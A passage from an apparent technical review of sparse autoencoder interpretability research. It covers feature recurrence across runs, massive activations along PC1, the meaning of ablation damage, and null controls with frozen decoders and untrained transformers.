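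A more direct correction, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, removes the PC1 component from each activation before it is passed to the SAE, then adds that component back to the reconstruction. In the models where important features had recurred unusually rarely, this raised the share of the 50 most important features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The ten most important features were then 1.4 to 2 times as likely to have a match as the average feature. The SAEs also reconstructed activations outside PC1 more accurately in every model tested.

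In crosscoders, which are similar dictionaries trained on two sets of activations at once, removing PC1 from both sets raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 3–4% to 83–93%, while removing a random direction brought no comparable gain. Across whole dictionaries, 44–68% of features had a match with or without bypass, so PC1 explains why the most damaging features fail to recur but not why dictionaries disagree in general.

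Researchers can also keep an existing SAE and exclude features with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 from the ranking. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of live features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 have a match. In GPT-2, the average damage from ablating a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so including the tiles had made the top 50 look about seven times as influential.

### Models and SAE types that escape

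The effect depends on the language model and the SAE. The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important features that had a match in another run. The last column gives the rate for the whole TopK dictionary.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 | All TopK features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 97 | 46 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 6 | 18 | 12 | 100 | 47 |
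| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 97 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 99 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 81 | 73 | 76 | 97 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 95 | 58 |

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty avoid this problem in every model, as expected from the penalty argument. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, every type of SAE avoids it. The problem also depends on the layer. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 TopK features have a match without any correction.

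Llama is an intermediate case despite its dominant PC1. Delisle and Tan's explanation is that Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the start-of-text token, so its tiles are active almost only there. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's important features rarely recur even though its massive activations also occur mainly at the first position (leaving out that position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4%). It might matter that Llama's first token is always the same special marker, whereas GPT-2's is ordinary text.

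### How the two results fit together

Tiles make up about 1% of live features, so they can dominate the top of a ranking without changing the overall relation between importance and recurrence. Across all features, the rank correlation between the two was positive in every model, at 0.11 to 0.19. In Delisle and Tan's results for GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 features had a match, but their figures imply that about 66% of those ranked 51 to 150 did, and about 74% of those ranked 151 to 300. The rate for the whole dictionary was 47%. Apart from the tiles, the more important features in GPT-2 recur more often, which agrees with the masking experiment.

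The masking experiment also drew its features at random, so it would have included few tiles. Doubling the size of the dictionary did not increase the number of tiles in GPT-2. If Gerasimov and colleagues' larger dictionaries also contained about 65 tiles, these would have made up only about 4% of the unstable features. Masking even a few should have done visible damage, however, so tiles may have been rarer still. The SAEs in the masking experiment explained 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. Those in Delisle and Tan's study explained 99.6% of the total variance but only 86% of the variance outside PC1. The 89% figure is much closer to 86%, which suggests that massive activations had little influence on the masking experiment's data, perhaps because of how the researchers sampled or normalised the activations.

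A correlation of 0.11 to 0.19 is weak, and even at the upper end, importance explains less than 4% of the variation in recurrence ranks. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because the ranking used only about 33,000 tokens, and a feature active on one token in a thousand would have appeared only about 33 times. But the correlation could arise without privileged directions. Common features are easier for an SAE to learn, and ablating them affects more tokens, so frequency alone could make importance and recurrence rise together. The masking experiment is better evidence on this point because it accounted for frequency, although it did not account for strength.

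### What ablation damage measures

Ablating a feature removes one term from a particular SAE's sum while keeping the others fixed. The effect on the loss therefore depends on both how the SAE divides an activation into features and how the network uses that activation.

This problem arises with parent and child features as well as PC1, because SAEs can divide an activation between parent and child in different ways. If p is now the parent's direction and c the child's, one SAE might write the activation as p + c and another as 2p + (c − p). Ablating the parent removes p in the first case and 2p in the second. For a small perturbation, the KL divergence would be about four times as large with the second SAE, even though the network and its activation are the same. Ablation can also understate a feature's importance. If two latents have the same direction and contribute equally, ablating either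 one removes only half of their combined contribution.

The result also depends on the replacement value. On tokens where a feature was active, Delisle and Tan replaced its value with other positive values from its own activations instead of zero. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features by this measure had a match, without any change to the SAE. If tiles have similar strengths each time they are active, this replacement would leave most of the cancellation intact. In Pythia-1.4B, however, only 27.5% had a match, so this method does not reliably remove the effect.

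Comparing ablation with doubling, as Lindsey did, might help identify broken cancellation. In the two-feature example, ablating v₁ leaves an error of −866u and doubling it leaves +866u, so both should do severe damage. Lindsey found that ablation did more damage on average, but a small number of tiles for which both do severe damage might not show up in that average.

Large ablation damage was also a poor guide to which features could control a specific behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed by changing those features' activations. With the original rankings, this never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with PC1, the success rates were 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. In Gemma-2-2B, where tiles do not dominate the ranking, the rate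 was about 65% with or without these features.

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) make a stronger claim in *PHYSSAE*, that a feature's causal role can be stable even when the feature is not. They trained SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, covering six equations in total. Matched features from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, and only 1 to 2% reached 0.7. The formula for random directions gives about 0.31 for the best match in a dictionary of this size, so the dictionaries agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. They still report that the effects of ablation were consistently localised. On average, 80% of the change in a network's output fell within 32% of the points in space and time, compared with 59% for principal components.

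This is weak evidence for a stable causal role. Patil and colleagues measured how stable localisation was across different physics networks, not across SAEs trained on the same network. They report variation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results list standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.33. On average, features that tracked a physical quantity were also slightly less localised than control features with similar activation levels.

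The measure provides little information about directions. The SAE is applied to the network's last hidden layer, and the output is a linear function of that layer. Ablating a feature therefore changes the output at each point by the feature's activation there multiplied by a constant. The feature's direction affects the size of the constant, but only its activation determines where the output changes.

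## Controls with random dictionaries and untrained networks

Researchers often cite as evidence that SAEs find a network's real features the fact that SAE features are readable and can be used to detect concepts and edit a model's answers. A null test repeats the measurement after removing something that should be essential, such as the SAE's freedom to learn or the network's own training. If the score barely falls, a high score does not show that what was removed was responsible for it.

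Comparing a trained SAE with a control is informative only if the control lacks the property being tested and the score can drop when that property is missing. A higher score for the trained SAE would still not settle whether its features are privileged directions, because a dictionary fitted to any structured data should beat a random one, whether or not the network uses the dictionary's directions.

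### Partly frozen SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests showed that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features, also ran null tests on real language models. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. For each SAE, they trained three controls on the same data with the same settings:

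- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each feature direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder vectors stay random, while the SAE learns its feature directions and the thresholds at which latents become active.

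They drew the random vectors in two ways, isotropic and covariance-matched. For each control, their main comparisons use the draw that worked better, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the other two. Only the frozen decoder has fully random feature directions. In the frozen encoder, the random part determines when each latent activates.

Besides explained variance, they measured automatic interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, they tested descriptions of latents much as Paulo and Belrose did, with GPT-4o-mini judging 100 passages per latent. For sparse probing, they picked the latent whose activation best separated examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that latent alone. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both tests. For causal editing, they used a benchmark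 called RAVEL. A typical edit replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The goal is for the model to place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

In the headline comparison, the controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, while trained SAEs scored 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72. But no single control produced all three results. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. These are the separate results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma:

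| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

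The soft-frozen decoder's interpretability score averaged 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Trained SAEs did significantly better than the controls in many but not all of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, although the researchers conclude that the controls match trained SAEs. Across the three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

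### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder matches a trained SAE at editing the model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are too close to random to represent the model's features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They infer that the SAE must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions.

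That calculation rules out an exact match, but a latent can still get fairly close to a feature. How close is a matter of simple geometry, which their paper does not work out. By the earlier formula for the largest of many random cosines, the best of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine of about √(2 ln 73,728 / 2,304) = 0.099 with any chosen target, which is an angle of 84.3 degrees. Keeping a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a rotation of up to 36.9 degrees. If the latent rotates straight toward the target, 47.5 degrees remain, and the cosine with the target becomes

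0.099 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.6 ≈ 0.68

This cosine is just short of the usual 0.7 threshold for a match and almost seven times the best cosine in a fixed random dictionary. It depends little on how close the latent starts to the target. A latent that starts at right angles to a target can still reach a cosine of 0.6, so the SAE could move each of its latents about that close to a different target.

A sum of several latents can come even closer to a target. If two latents each have a cosine of 0.6 with the target and their remaining components are at right angles to each other, their sum has a cosine of 0.73 with it. With five such latents, the cosine is 0.86. An SAE with 160 active latents has enough of them to form such combinations.

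Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter constraints. The table shows their results alongside those for the fully frozen isotropic decoder. Its second column applies the same geometry to each constraint.

| Minimum cosine with start | Best possible cosine with a target | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
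| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.10 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They take the small change in probing and editing scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as further evidence that the scores do not depend on learned directions. But the editing score falls sharply when the directions are frozen. Allowing them to rotate by just 18 degrees closes three-quarters of the gap in editing score between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE, even though the learned component then makes up less than 10% of each direction's squared length.

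After 5% of the training steps, a normally trained JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training, although most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training. The result suggests that small coordinated movements of many latents are enough for good reconstruction.

The soft-frozen decoder therefore suggests only that an SAE can get a full editing score even if none of its latents has a cosine similarity above about 0.68 with the model's own features, so a high score on the benchmark does not show that an SAE has found those features precisely. The control cannot show that random directions work as well as learned ones.

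### Results for the fully frozen decoder

The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control for feature directions, and it reconstructs activations much worse than the trained SAE does. The isotropic version still explains 43% of the variance, but we can infer little about the activations from this, because a large random dictionary can partly reconstruct any vector.

A rough calculation, also absent from the paper, estimates how much variance random directions should explain. If we add together the 160 random directions with the highest cosines to any given vector, weighting each by its cosine, the best rescaling of the sum explains about s/(1 + s) of the vector's squared length, where s is the sum of the squared cosines. For the Gemma dictionaries, s is about 0.69, which gives 41%. For the larger Llama dictionary in 4,096 dimensions, s is about 0.43, which gives 30%. The isotropic frozen BatchTopK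 decoders explained 43% and 40% of the variance at the two Gemma layers and 27% in Llama, about what the number of directions alone would produce even on vectors with no structure.

The trained SAE left 15% of the variance unexplained at layer 12, compared with 57% for the isotropic frozen decoder and 43% for the covariance-matched one. The gap between the trained SAE and the covariance-matched decoder shows that the trained SAE has learned more than the data's covariance.

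On editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.55 to 0.56 with BatchTopK at layer 12, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. The frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over that baseline. Across all three layers, it was significantly worse than the trained SAE in 10 of 12 comparisons.

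The editing scores at the other two layers are less informative because trained SAEs scored only 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama. Even a useless control would have scored nearly as high. In one Llama run, the frozen decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on single-latent probing, scoring 0.692 against 0.721. The gap was wider at layer 19, where the best frozen BatchTopK decoder scored 0.730 and the trained SAE 0.806. Probing and interpretability scores both use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder learns freely in this control. These results show that an SAE can have useful, readable latents without learned feature directions, so neither measure is good evidence that the directions are special.

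The frozen encoder is a better control for activation patterns, and some of its latents were interpretable too. One possible reason is that tokens with similar meanings often have similar activations, so the tokens furthest along a random direction may belong to one recognisable group. Probing also involves choosing the best latent from tens of thousands, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some latents will match a concept by chance.

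They also consider the objection that SAE features may be meaningful only in groups. In five-latent probes, they report gaps of 3 to 8% between trained SAEs and the best control. The gap from the fully frozen decoder alone was 5 to 11 percentage points. At layer 19, the BatchTopK probe's error rate rose from 10% to 17%.

Some of the similarity between trained SAEs and controls may come from imprecise benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the evaluation suite that Korznikov and colleagues used for probing and editing. He recommends against using two of its other measures, and found that the rest give different results when repeated with a new seed and distinguish poorly between SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues advise comparing trained SAEs with controls on each measure separately, and say their results should not be taken as a judgment of SAEs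 in general.

### SAEs on untrained networks

A frozen SAE tests the contribution of the SAE's training. To test the contribution of the network's training, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four alternatives:

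- the same model before any training;
- a re-randomised model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces each trained weight matrix;
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, along with the matrix that turns the final activations into token scores;
- a noise-input control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so that a word never has the same input vector twice.

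A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. Heap and colleagues scored these judgments by the probability that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrect one, so chance is 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise-input control scored near chance. The randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures in most cases.

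In the 70-million-parameter model, latents from the randomised versions were less interpretable than those from the trained one, but the gap narrowed as models grew. The gap in small models fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores could separate a trained one-layer model from a random one. The re-randomised models also resembled the trained model more closely than the original model did before training. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

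One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the text that activated it most strongly and calculated qₜ, the share of its total activation that fell on token type t. They then computed the entropy

−Σₜ qₜ ln qₜ

The entropy of a latent's activations across token types is zero if the latent responds to only one type, and about 2.1 nats if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there depend more on context and less on individual words. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

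High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract. The noise-input control had high entropy throughout because its latents had no consistent connection to any token. However, a latent that scores high on both entropy and interpretability responds to many different tokens in a way that a description can capture. Together, the two measures suggest that trained networks contain features that random ones lack, even when average interpretability is the same.

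### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the input already has sparse structure, and random weights preserve it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sum of new directions, the columns of WD, with the same sparse strengths. An SAE could find those directions even though W is untrained. In a language model, the simplest case is a token's embedding, which is the same each time the token appears.

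The second explanation is that random networks themselves create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one nonlinear step and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. SAEs could describe input data built from sparse features much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, but the difference was small for the outputs. This suggests that the random network made even the noise look fairly sparse. The experiments support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues don't settle which matters more in full-size random transformers.

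If a random network turns sparse patterns in text into fixed directions, SAEs trained on it with different seeds could learn the same directions. Features would then recur even though the network had never learned to use them. To find out how much of the recurrence in trained models comes from training, researchers could count matching features across SAE seeds in an untrained network of the same size.

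The effect test is harder to apply to untrained models, which predict text so badly that their loss is high with or without the SAE's reconstruction. Heap and colleagues therefore do not consider the change in loss meaningful. Researchers could still measure how far a perturbation moves the output, but they could not tell whether it damaged a useful computation.

The similarity between trained and random networks may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess games than in random transformers. They suggest that language differs because many of its meaningful units, such as unusual words, are already rare and distinct in the input. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on how several pieces relate and need not appear as a sparse pattern.

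Their language experiments use one family of models and one main collection of text. They object to using average interpretability scores as evidence of learned computation, but say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from random ones.

### Features of the data and features of the model

These controls give some empirical support to a more general argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. An SAE trained only on activations is fitted to features of the activations, and the post argues that these will often differ from features of the model.

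In the post's simplest example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. The model treats the numbers as independent, but the curve still appears in its activations, so an SAE may devote many latents to segments of it. Those latents would describe the data accurately but not the model's computation.

A model might also use a pattern but divide it up differently from the SAE. Suppose the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn blue, red, square and circle, with two latents active per input, or it could learn one latent for each combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, although the model uses the separate properties.

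Sparsity sometimes favours separate properties over combinations. If all nine pairings of three colours and three shapes were present at once, an SAE would need six active latents to represent the colours and shapes separately, but nine to represent the pairings. The authors accept, in a reply to comments on the post, that SAEs can learn separate properties in such cases. They argue that an SAE learns whichever description is sparser, which may not be the one the model uses.

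Another example is variation in activations that is only a by-product of computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only the single weighted sum that gives the answer. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the output, but the activations also vary along others. Nothing in an SAE's training objective singles out the direction that matters. One commenter pointed out that the output's gradients identify this direction, because they are all multiples of it. The authors agree that such information helps, and take this as support for their view that activations alone are not enough.

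Other commenters replied that once researchers find a feature, they can test it by changing it. If the output changes as expected, the model probably uses the feature, and if nothing happens, the feature may only describe the data. This test could deal with the curve example. The authors accept that interventions provide some evidence, but ask how researchers would distinguish the model's true feature from a direction with high cosine similarity to it. The soft-frozen decoder shows that this problem is real, since its directions are at least partly random and still work as well as trained ones for editing the model.

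Training on more of the model is another possible remedy. End-to-end SAEs take the model's output into account, and transcoders, a related kind of dictionary, learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Another commenter noted that if a layer only rotates the curve in the first example, the curve appears in both the layer's input and its output, so a transcoder would also learn features for it. The authors agree that current versions of these methods do not solve every case.

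The most fundamental disagreement is about what SAEs are for. One commenter argued that a model does not use human concepts at all, and that an SAE is useful if it translates the model's activity into terms people understand. On this view, it hardly matters whether the model has one feature for "red square" or separate features for "red" and "square", because researchers can work out the effect of one from the other. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations with no reconstruction error. The commenter answered that we cannot tell from neurons which concepts are present, but could from a good SAE.

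This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a practical tool, but it gives up the claim that their directions are privileged. It also depends on the SAE's descriptions being informative about the trained model, and Heap and colleagues' results show that readable descriptions alone do not establish this. By its own account, the post's argument is not decisive, hence "may be doomed" in its title. Its examples show how an SAE can find the wrong directions, but how often this happens in real language models is an empirical question.
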